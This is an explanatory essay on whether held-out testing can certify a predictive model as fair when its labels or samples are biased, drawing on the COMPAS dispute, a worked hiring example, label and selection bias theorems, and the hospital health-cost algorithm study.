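# Whether held-out test data can show that a model is fair when the data themselves are biased

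## How held-out testing works and what a fairness test measures

A predictive model estimates an unknown fact about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, from facts already on file. Banks, employers and courts use such models when they decide on loans, job applications and release before trial. Most are built with machine learning. An algorithm searches past cases with known outcomes for patterns that connect the facts with the outcome, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new people. The field of algorithmic fairness studies whether such models treat people and groups fairly. Much of its evidence comes from held-out testing, in which a developer keeps some of the past cases back, runs the finished model on them and compares the errors across groups. Researchers disagree about what this procedure measures, and therefore about how much it can establish when the past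 cases are themselves biased.

### The split and the sampling guarantee

The developer usually has a single dataset and splits it at random into a training set and a held-out test set, which the developer uses only to measure the finished model. In *Robustness of Fairness*, for example, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty shuffled 6,150 records of criminal defendants, trained their models on 5,000 and held out the other 1,150. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a tutorial from the French computing laboratory LORIA, also rules out using the test set to choose hyperparameters, the settings that a developer adjusts between training runs. A developer who picks the settings that score best on the test records has in effect trained on them.

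Splitting the data into training and test sets guards against memorising. A model that only stores each training record with its outcome will be right every time on the training set, but can only guess for a new person. High accuracy on the training set therefore "means nothing", in the words of *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. *Datasets*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, quotes a 1973 complaint that early researchers in pattern recognition often relied on training accuracy anyway. The split is now so basic that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls it the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

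Shuffling the records before splitting them also matters. *Datasets* describes a collection of handwritten digits in which the training part came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the test part from high school students. A model trained on the first part and tested on the second has to handle both new digits and a new kind of writer. The researchers who turned the collection into the MNIST benchmark mixed the two sources before splitting them, so that training and test records came from the same population.

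Statistics gives a precise reason for trusting a test of this kind. Call the process that generated the available records, training and test alike, the observed distribution. If the test records are independent draws from the observed distribution, and the developer fixed the model without consulting them, then a rate measured on them is probably close to the value of that rate under the observed distribution. Hoeffding's inequality puts numbers on "probably" and "close". In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give in their lecture notes, for n test records and any margin ε:

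P( |measured rate − rate under the observed distribution| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin at 95% confidence, √(ln 40 / (2n)). Increasing the test set from 1,000 records to 100,000 shrinks the margin tenfold, from about 4.3 percentage points to about 0.43. The bound holds for any kind of model and any observed distribution.

The statistical guarantee from held-out testing depends on the model being fixed before the test. Dive into Deep Learning warns against testing one model after another on the same test set. If each of twenty models has a 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one score is misleading could be as high as 100%. The problem is worse if the scores of earlier models influence the design of later ones.

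The other condition is that the records come from the target distribution, the distribution of people and true outcomes against which one wants to judge fairness. More records tighten the bound around a rate's value under the observed distribution, but the bound does not extend to a target distribution that differs from it. Even a small difference can matter. *Datasets* describes an experiment in which Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by an amount equal to about five years of progress in the field. They attributed the drop to a slight difference in distribution. Overuse of the old test sets was another obvious possible explanation, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the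 new ones.

### The fairness measures on one table of counts

A fairness test applies the same method to each group. The tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* describes it as computing one statistic for each group and then measuring how far the results differ. Fairness measures vary in which statistic they compare.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. That new arrest is the recorded label, the outcome written in the data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and gives these figures:

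| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Here, a positive label means a new arrest, and a positive prediction means a higher-risk rating. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label. The recorded base rate is 51% for black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454). Both figures are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica made a processing error when assembling the dataset. Correcting the error lowers the share of all defendants with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%, but has little effect on the true and false positive rates.

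The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the model flags. It is 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) for black defendants and 505 of 966 (52%) for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the model flags. Its denominator in this table is everyone without a new arrest, flagged or not, so the rate is 805 of 1,795 (45%) for black defendants and 349 of 1,488 (23%) for white defendants.

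That denominator is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides by everyone whom the model predicts to have the trait, which gives a different quantity, 37% for black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% for white defendants (349 of 854). On these counts, the error reverses the gap, making the rate higher for white defendants.

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it, along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, that compares only the true positive rates. COMPAS fails equalized odds because its true positive rates differ between groups by 20 percentage points and its false positive rates by 21. The lookup-table model described above would pass on its own training records, with a true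 positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so a fairness test needs held-out records as much as an accuracy test does.

Statistical parity requires each group to receive positive predictions at the same rate. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 59% of black defendants (2,174 of 3,696) and 35% of white defendants (854 of 2,454), so it also fails this test.

Calibration within groups requires that, among people given a certain risk score, the share with the outcome equals that score in every group. For example, 30% of the women with a score of 0.3 should have the outcome, and so should 30% of the men with that score. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, so they cannot equal a share directly, but we can treat the two columns of the table as two scores. Across both groups, 62% of defendants rated higher risk and 32% of those rated low risk had a new arrest, so we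 can read the ratings as scores of 0.62 and 0.32. The shares with a new arrest were 63% and 35% for black defendants and 59% and 29% for white defendants. Calibration is not perfect, but the shares are within about three points of the scores, and these differences are far smaller than the gaps in error rates.

These measures have a larger sampling error than a rate computed over the whole test set, because n in Hoeffding's bound counts only the records in the rate's denominator. If a test set of 1,000 records includes 100 people from a minority, 50 of whom are negative, the margin for that minority's false positive rate is 19 points, against 4.3 points for a rate over the whole test set. Kamp and colleagues resampled their 1,150 held-out defendants with replacement 800 times. For a standard model that did not use race, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, while the gap between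 the groups' true positive rates had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. In ProPublica's much larger table, the margins on the two false positive rates are 3.2 and 3.5 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the 21-point difference between them.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white defendants with no new arrest to have been rated higher risk. According to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, meaning that among people rated higher risk, about the same share of each group is arrested again. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS also satisfied calibration. Northpointe also complained, in a passage that ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reproduces,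 that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. But Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at the stricter cut-off of 7 as well, so the choice of cut-off does not explain the disagreement.

The two sides used measures that generally cannot both hold when base rates differ. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the gap between two groups' average scores equals the gap between their base rates. Under equalized odds, people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with negative labels. The two gaps can then be equal only if everyone with a positive label scores 1 and everyone with a negative label scores 0.

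With recorded base rates of 51% and 39%, a calibrated score must have group averages 12 points apart. But if positive people average 0.6 and negative people 0.4 in both groups, the group averages differ by only 2.4 points. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can be calibrated within groups and also give equal average scores to the positive people of both groups, and to the negative people of both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They also proved an approximate version, so accepting near-equality does not easily avoid the conflict.

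For yes-or-no ratings Chouldechova derived an equation that shows the size of the effect. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of flagged people who are positive. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a tool had a positive predictive value of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, the recorded base rates in Broward County would give it a false positive rate of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Redesigning the tool could not close that gap without making one of the other two measures differ between the groups.

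Chouldechova concludes that the disparity ProPublica reported follows directly from applying a tool with predictive parity to groups whose recorded base rates differ. This does not show that the disparity is harmless. She points out that when a higher-risk rating brings a heavier penalty, people who do not reoffend will on average receive heavier penalties in the group with the higher false positive rate. Whether predictive parity matters more than equal error rates is an ethical question that arithmetic cannot settle.

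### Which measures need labels

To check statistical parity, a developer needs only each person's group and the model's prediction. A lender can run the check on new loan applicants years before anyone knows who will repay. True and false positive rates, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration within groups all compare predictions with outcomes, so they require a label for every person in the test. Calculating a base rate requires labels but no predictions.

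Many researchers prefer the measures that use labels. Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity would allow a lender to pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as it picked the same percentage of each group. Statistical parity would also forbid a perfect predictor wherever the outcome is more common in one group, whereas equalized odds always permits one. For example, a tool that predicted new arrests in Broward County perfectly would flag 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants, and so would fail statistical parity.

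"Perfect" in that argument means agreement with the label, and the only label available in a held-out test is the recorded one. For COMPAS, the recorded label is a new arrest within two years. The true label is the outcome that the recorded label is meant to represent, which here is a new crime.

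## The objection: a test set with the same bias cannot reveal it

If the available records are biased, a random split puts the same bias in both the training set and the test set. A model can then learn the bias from the training records and score well by repeating it on the test records. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that trains a model to predict employees' performance reviews, uses it to score job applicants, and checks its fairness on held-out records. The company wants to know who would be a good employee, but performance reviews are often discriminatory. The model may therefore pass the fairness check only because the check uses the same biased reviews.

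Researchers have known of this problem for years. Even so, according to Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, most studies that compare methods for reducing bias still test them on biased data. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The test records come from the observed distribution.
2. The observed distribution differs from the target distribution in a way that depends on group.
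3. A fairness measure computed on the test records estimates the value of that measure under the observed distribution.
4. The same observed records are compatible with several target distributions, and the model is fair under some of them and unfair under others.

The conclusion is that the test alone cannot certify that the model is fair. The first three premises establish that the test measures the wrong distribution. The fourth implies that a developer cannot work out the right answer from the same records either.

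### The hiring example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and 500 in each group are qualified. Assessors judge everyone in group A correctly, but in group B they record 200 qualified applicants as unqualified. These 200 are the only applicants from their school. The records show 500 qualified applicants in group A and 300 in group B. The same assessors produced the training records and treated earlier applicants from that school the same way.

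A model that uses the school can learn to copy the records exactly. It then accepts 500 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, whereas a hypothetical model that predicts the truth accepts the 500 qualified applicants in each group. Here a positive label means "qualified", so a false positive is an unqualified person whom the model accepts.

| Model | Measured against | Accuracy | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
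|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | Records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the records | Truth | 90% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicts the truth | Records | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 28.6% |
| Predicts the truth | Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Measured against the records, the copying model has perfect accuracy and perfect equalized odds, yet it accepts only 60% of the applicants in group B who are actually qualified. The model that predicts the truth appears to make 200 mistakes, all in group B, where it accepts 200 of the 700 people whom the assessors marked as unqualified. A developer who relied on the test would pick the unfair model because it scores better on both accuracy and fairness.

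Now suppose that only 300 applicants in group B are qualified and that the assessors made no mistakes. Every applicant has the same file and the same recorded label as before. Here the copying model really is perfect, and the other model accepts 200 unqualified people from group B. The two datasets are identical, so the developer cannot use any calculation on them to determine which situation produced them.

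Statisticians call a quantity identified if perfect knowledge of the observed distribution would determine its value. The copying model's true positive rate for group B is not identified, because the records don't show how many of the 700 rejected applicants are qualified. If the 300 positive records are right and k of the rejected applicants are qualified, the rate is 300/(300 + k), which is 100% if k is 0, 60% if k is 200 and 30% if k is 700.

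A school with 200 applicants and no qualified ones looks suspicious because of what we already believe about schools. A test that compares predictions with records would not give us any reason for suspicion.

### Whether the records differ from the target

The first premise holds whenever a developer splits one dataset at random. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test records are then likely to share the biases of the training records. The premise fails if the test records come from elsewhere, such as a second panel of assessors who do not share the prejudice against the school.

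The argument also applies when every label is right but some people are missing. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, consider a bank that will use its model on all applicants but knows who repaid only among those it approved. They simulated 100,000 applicants and chose cut-offs that gave both groups the same true positive rate among approved applicants. For the disadvantaged group, the cut-off was always higher than the one they obtained with data on all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much one can still learn about accuracy and fairness when the testing data lack some outcomes.

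Whether the observed and target distributions differ by group is an empirical question, and the answer can vary within a single dataset. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the evidence on arrests in the United States. Surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, but black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor. A fairness test that uses arrests for violence as its label is therefore more reliable than one that uses all arrests.

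Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research and judged that each had at least one of three problems: a label that is a poor stand-in for the intended outcome, missing people or outcomes, or a decision-maker's policy that affects the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. About 60% had all three. These judgements identify problems but do not measure how much the problems distort comparisons between groups.

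If the two distributions differ by group, the test result may well be wrong. The objection still holds, however, if the developer merely cannot rule out a difference. The result may then be right, but the test has not shown that it is, which is enough to block certification.

### Why more data do not help

The copying model's measured true positive rate in group B is 100%. Hoeffding's inequality gives this figure a margin of about 7.8 points with 300 positive records, and would give it about 0.8 points with 30,000. The true rate of 60% is far outside both margins, and the larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

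Opinion surveys provide real cases, because their estimates can sometimes be checked later against an official count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, studied a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. A more careful survey of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. At its worst, the large survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people.

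Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found the same pattern in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The unweighted responses of 4,222 people in Texas estimated Donald Trump's share of the vote there about as accurately as a random sample of 19 people would, and those of 88 people in Wyoming did about as well as a random sample of 17. The estimates for the smallest states were within the usual margins of error, while those for California and Texas were off by more than ten standard deviations.

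Both analyses use the same formula. For a population of N people and n responses:

error = (correlation between responding and the answer) × √((N − n)/n) × (standard deviation of the answer)

The middle term falls to zero when everyone responds, so a complete count would remove this kind of selection bias. It would not remove label bias, because if the same assessors judged every applicant in the country in the same way, they would still record 40% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

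Cross-validation does not help either. A developer divides the data into, say, five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. If the developer divided the 2,000 hiring records this way, each part would hold about 40 of the mislabelled applicants, and a model that learned the pattern would score 100% on every part.

### Looking for the bias inside the data

Some researchers try to find label bias without correct labels to compare against. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adapts a method called confident learning, which flags a label as suspect when a trained model confidently predicts a different one. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training record affects a model's errors.

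Methods of this kind can find labels that clash with a pattern in the rest of the data. In the hiring example, the wrong labels themselves form a pattern. Every applicant from the school is labeled "unqualified", so a model trained on the records predicts that label for them with full confidence, and no label stands out. Correcting the training labels would increase the model's measured errors on test records from the same assessors. To detect the bias, a developer would have to assume something about the correct labels, for example that qualification does not depend on school.

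A more modest approach, which statisticians call partial identification, is to assume a limit on how wrong the records might be and calculate the range of true values that a fairness measure could take. Fawkes and colleagues use software to search all the distributions that could have produced the records for the smallest and largest possible values of the measure. They tried this on a model they had trained to satisfy equalized odds on US census records. With at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the true violation of equalized odds could have been as large as the measure permits. This worst case would require an unlucky arrangement of errors, but it is consistent with the records.

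Fogliato and colleagues applied the same idea to COMPAS, the risk score from the previous section. They supposed that some white defendants committed a new crime without being arrested, in addition to any black defendants who did so. COMPAS passed their test of calibration when reoffending was measured by arrests. As few as 20 of these "hidden recidivists" would make it fail, if all 20 had a risk score of 8. When the researchers prevented such a concentration by assuming that at most 10% of the reoffenders at any score escaped arrest, the number rose only to 30.

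### Whether a failed test proves unfairness

Failing a test on biased data does not prove that a model is unfair, either. In the hiring example, the model that predicts the truth fails equalized odds on the records. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar possibility in real data. They built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated the risk that white offenders would be arrested again. But if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had committed new crimes without being arrested, only 6.9% of white reoffenders, the score would be calibrated as a predictor of new crimes.

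Other failures are much harder to explain away. On ProPublica's counts, about 296 white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists for the white base rate to reach the 51% recorded for black defendants. By Fogliato and colleagues' formulas, the actual false positive rate for white defendants would then be between 4% and 29%, compared with 45% for black defendants. Their actual true positive rate would be between 40% and 63%, compared with 72%. Both gaps remain no matter which white defendants are the hidden recidivists, and for most possible selections the gaps are wider than the ones ProPublica measured.

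This result matters for the COMPAS dispute because some commentators had attributed the gap in error rates to unequal base rates. But it assumes that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit, and that arrests record all reoffending among black defendants. A failed test therefore proves unfairness only when combined with an assumption about the labels, though a fairly weak assumption is sometimes enough.

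Statistical parity is a partial exception, because it uses no labels. The copying model accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B in either world. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, likewise found that statistical parity can withstand some kinds of data error that cause serious violations of equalized odds. But whether the 20-point gap is unfair still depends on how many people in group B are qualified. In the world where only 300 are, a perfect predictor would produce the same gap.

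### Whether the argument proves too much

Any measurement can be wrong. If the mere possibility of error prevents us from certifying a model as fair, it seems we cannot trust a thermometer or a medical trial either, and an argument that rules out all measurement must contain a mistake.

The reply is that a fairness test compares groups, so an error that affects both groups equally distorts the result less than an error that affects only one. Suppose the assessors had also overlooked 40% of the qualified applicants in group A. A model that copied the records would then find 60% of the qualified people in each group. The firm would lose many good applicants, but the model's pass on equalized odds would be correct.

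Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, proved a general version of this. Call the share of truly positive people whom the records list as negative the miss rate. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, then:

gap in true positive rates on the true labels = |recorded TPR − recorded FPR| × |miss rate in A − miss rate in B|

In the original example, the formula gives a gap of (100% − 0%) × 40% = 40 points, the difference between 100% and 60%. When the miss rates are equal, the gap is zero. The formula also implies that, for the same difference in miss rates, a model that fits the records more closely will have a larger true gap.

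The proof assumes that, within each group, the model's predictions carry no information about the truth beyond what the record contains. Without that condition, equal miss rates are not enough. Suppose the records wrongly mark 200 qualified people in each group as negative, and a model accepts everyone with a positive record plus 200 others from each group. In group A the 200 others are the wrongly marked applicants, and in group B they are unqualified. On the records, both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 28.6%, so the model passes. But it accepts every qualified person in group A and 60% of those in group B.

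Purely random label errors can also distort measurements of fairness. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped test labels at random while leaving the model unchanged. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the model's measured calibration error by at least 20%. On every dataset, this error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest.

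Random error is easier to discover than shared bias. Two assessors who make independent mistakes will disagree about some applicants, and the amount of disagreement indicates how often they are wrong. Assessors who share a prejudice against a school will agree, and asking more of them will only make their judgements look better supported. People can trust a thermometer because they can check it against instruments that do not share its faults, but a held-out test on biased records checks the assessors' judgements against more judgements by the same assessors.

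Researchers in other fields accept the objection but still measure. *Criterion Theory and Development* (Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, 2024) covers the parallel problem of validating a hiring test against a measure of job performance, and warns that conclusions based on a faulty measure have little value and may mislead people who rely on them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) holds that measuring something unobservable always involves assumptions, which researchers should state and test before they use the results. Fairness research often omits this step. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021), a paper from Facebook, observes that many papers acknowledge that labels may be biased but few measure the bias.

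The strength of the objection also depends on the label. A bank's record of whether a borrower repaid leaves little room for label bias because it closely matches what happened, while an assessor's opinion of an applicant leaves much more. The bank still lacks outcomes for the people it turned away, however.

### What the test result depends on

Several other problems with testing look similar but have different remedies. A held-out test exposes overfitting, in which a model memorises its training records, but the copying model does equally well on training and test records. More records make up for a small sample. A population may also change after the test. Peng and colleagues question the expectation that future data will resemble past data, since the causes of an old bias may not recur. In that case, the result may have been right at the time of the test, and the developer can use new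 records to find out that it is now out of date. With the biased assessors, the result is wrong from the start, and testing on new records from the same assessors will keep producing it.

Test results can still be useful despite this objection, but they depend on an assumption about the data, which a developer can often state in numbers. If the hiring firm's 300 positive records are right, its model finds at least 90% of the qualified applicants in group B as long as no more than 33 of the 700 people it rejects are qualified, because 300/(300 + 33) is just over 90%. The held-out records supply the 300 and the 700, but the firm needs other evidence, such as a work trial for a random sample of the people the model rejects, to support the limit of 33.

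## Wrong labels and missing people: what each does to fairness measures

The hiring firm's limit of 33 overlooked applicants is an assumption about wrong labels. Records can also mislead because some people are missing from them. Wrong labels and missing people distort different fairness measures, so a developer who knows which fault is present can still rely on some of the test results.

### Two formal definitions

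Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, treat each kind of bias as a process that turns the target distribution into the observed distribution. Under label bias, everyone appears in the data with the right features, but some people have the wrong label. Within a group, let m again be the miss rate, and let w be the share of truly negative people whom the records list as positive. Now take all the members of the group who have the same features, and let t be the share of them who are truly positive. The share r with a positive record is then:

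r = (1 − m) · t + w · (1 − t)

r = w + (1 − m − w) · t

The first line adds the truly positive people with correct records to the truly negative people with wrong ones, and the second collects the terms in t. Within each group, the recorded probability is therefore a linear function of the true one, which is Favier and colleagues' Theorem 5.1. If assessors miss 40% of the qualified people in group B and make no other mistakes, a true probability of 90% becomes a recorded 54%, and 50% becomes 30%.

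The theorem assumes that m and w are the same for everyone in the group, whatever their features. The chance of a wrong label can therefore depend only on a person's group and true label. The hiring example breaks this condition because all the wrong labels belonged to applicants from one school.

Under selection bias, the labels are right but the data hold a distorted sample of people. Let k₁ be the share of a group's truly positive people who appear in the data, and k₀ the share of its truly negative people who do. Among people with the same features, the positive ones who appear are k₁ · t of the original number and the negative ones are k₀ · (1 − t). Dividing one by the other gives Theorem 5.2:

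observed odds = (k₁ / k₀) × true odds

Odds are the ratio of positive to negative people, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. If every qualified person in group B applies for a job but only half of the unqualified people do, the multiplier on the odds is 2. If 50% of the people with certain features are qualified, the figure in the data will be 66.7%, and a true figure of 20% will become 33.3%. If equal shares of qualified and unqualified people stay away, the multiplier is 1 and the group is smaller but otherwise unchanged. As with label bias, this assumes that a person's chance of appearing in the data can depend on their group and true label, but not otherwise on their features.

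Favier and colleagues suspect selection bias in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its system for choosing whom to audit rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risks. The system's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report a foreigner than a Dutch person for the same offence. Fraud by foreigners would then be over-represented in the data even if every recorded case were real.

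### How each bias changes the measures

Suppose groups A and B each contain 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people, and a model accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups. The model satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. The table shows what a developer would measure for group B if its data had either wrong labels or missing people. Group A's data are correct, so its figures match the "no fault" column.

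| Measure for group B | No fault | 40% of the qualified recorded as unqualified | Half of the unqualified missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 66.7% |
| Rate of positive predictions | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 37.1% | 20% |
| Share of accepted people with a positive label | 80% | 48% | 88.9% |

Wrong labels don't change the rate of positive predictions, which is calculated without labels. They don't change the true positive rate either. The assessors' mistakes don't depend on any feature, so the 300 qualified people with correct records are like a random sample of all 500, and the model accepts 80% of them too. The false positive rate does change, because the recorded negatives now include 200 qualified people. The model accepts 160 of these and 100 of the 500 unqualified people, so the measured rate is 260 of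 700, or about 37%, instead of 20%. A fair model therefore fails equalized odds when tested on these labels.

If the assessors had instead recorded 40% of A's unqualified people as qualified, A's false positive rate would be correct and its true positive rate would appear to be 62.9%. Liao and Naghizadeh proved a similar result for firms that use biased records to choose cut-offs. When the records miss qualified people in the disadvantaged group, cut-offs chosen for statistical parity or equal true positive rates still meet their criterion on the true labels, but cut-offs chosen for equal false positive rates do not. When the records count unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified, the cut-offs that generally fail are instead those chosen for equal true positive rates. Cut-offs chosen for statistical parity still achieve it under both kinds of error, but not under most errors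 in the features, such as test scores that are too low for one group.

Meeting a fairness measure in this way can still do harm. When its records miss qualified people, the firm in Liao and Naghizadeh's study sets higher cut-offs for both groups than it would with correct records. It treats the groups equally by its chosen measure but turns away good applicants from both.

These results depend on the model being unable to learn the label errors. In the hiring example, the measured true positive rate was wrong because the model could use the school to copy the assessors' mistakes. The formula from Wang, Liu and Levy covers that situation. Before relying on a measured true positive rate, a developer needs to know whether a model could use anything in the files to identify the people with wrong labels.

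Missing people have a different effect from wrong labels. When selection depends only on group and true label, the qualified people who remain in each group are typical of all the qualified people in that group, and the same is true of the unqualified. Both error rates stay correct, so a test of equalized odds is reliable, but a test of statistical parity is not. Even a perfect model would accept 500 of 1,000 people in group A (50%) and 500 of 750 in group B (66.7%). To lower group B's rate to 50%, a developer would have to reject 125 qualified people.

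Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. Favier and colleagues assume that both groups have the same true base rate in the target distribution, and that selection favours qualified people in one group but has no effect, or favours unqualified people, in the other. They prove that a model with exactly the right probabilities will then show a parity gap on the selected data however large the dataset becomes, as long as the features carry some information about the label. But whether the gap is a distortion depends on the target distribution. If the firm will only ever judge people who choose to apply, its applicants are the target distribution and nobody is missing from the data.

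Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the effects of wrong labels and missing people by introducing each fault into the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. In one task, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and its true positive rate was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. When the researchers relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, the gap grew to 21 points. When they relabelled 80%, it reached 52 points. When they instead removed 80% of the women from the training data, high and low earners alike, the gap was 9 points.

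The two theorems help explain the contrast. Removing women regardless of their income gives a multiplier of 1, so the relationship between features and income stays the same among the women who remain. Relabelling 20% of high-earning women as low earners cuts every woman's recorded probability of a high income by a fifth. A model that can tell men from women and predicts a high income when the recorded probability is above 50% will therefore predict one for a woman only when her true probability is above 62.5%. If the relabelling was random, a test set with the same errors would still have revealed the wider gap, because random errors of this kind do not change the measured true positive rate.

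The damage also depended on how well the other features identified a person's group, because a model that cannot tell the groups apart spreads the effect of the errors over both. In the COMPAS data and a set of employment records, the other features identified group poorly, and relabelling every positive member of the disadvantaged group did not significantly change the gap.

### Health costs as a label for health need

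The best-known case of label bias comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that selected patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the label it predicted was the cost of a patient's care in the following year.

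The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The tool did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

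The tool looked fair when measured against its own label, cost. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked calibration on held-out cost records would have found little wrong.

The algorithm was far from fair when measured against health. At the 97th percentile of risk score, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The gap arose because the label was cost, and black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to underestimate black patients' needs. To explain the difference in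 cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care even when they have insurance, and to discrimination and mistrust between black patients and the health system.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of black patients above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% comes from this simulation, not from a retrained model.

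The researchers also trained new models, with the same method but different labels, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The switch made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Otherwise the models predicted one another's outcomes about equally well, so a developer comparing them on accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of label nearly doubled the share of black patients.

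Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a recorded label. Ceccon and colleagues note that patients with poor access to care are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses. If so, the diagnoses would understate black patients' needs too. The laboratory results, which are a partial check on the diagnoses, point in the same direction.

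The shortfall in costs also probably does not meet Favier and colleagues' condition. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, so the error probably varied with the type of illness. A model given diagnoses and past treatments can learn this pattern.

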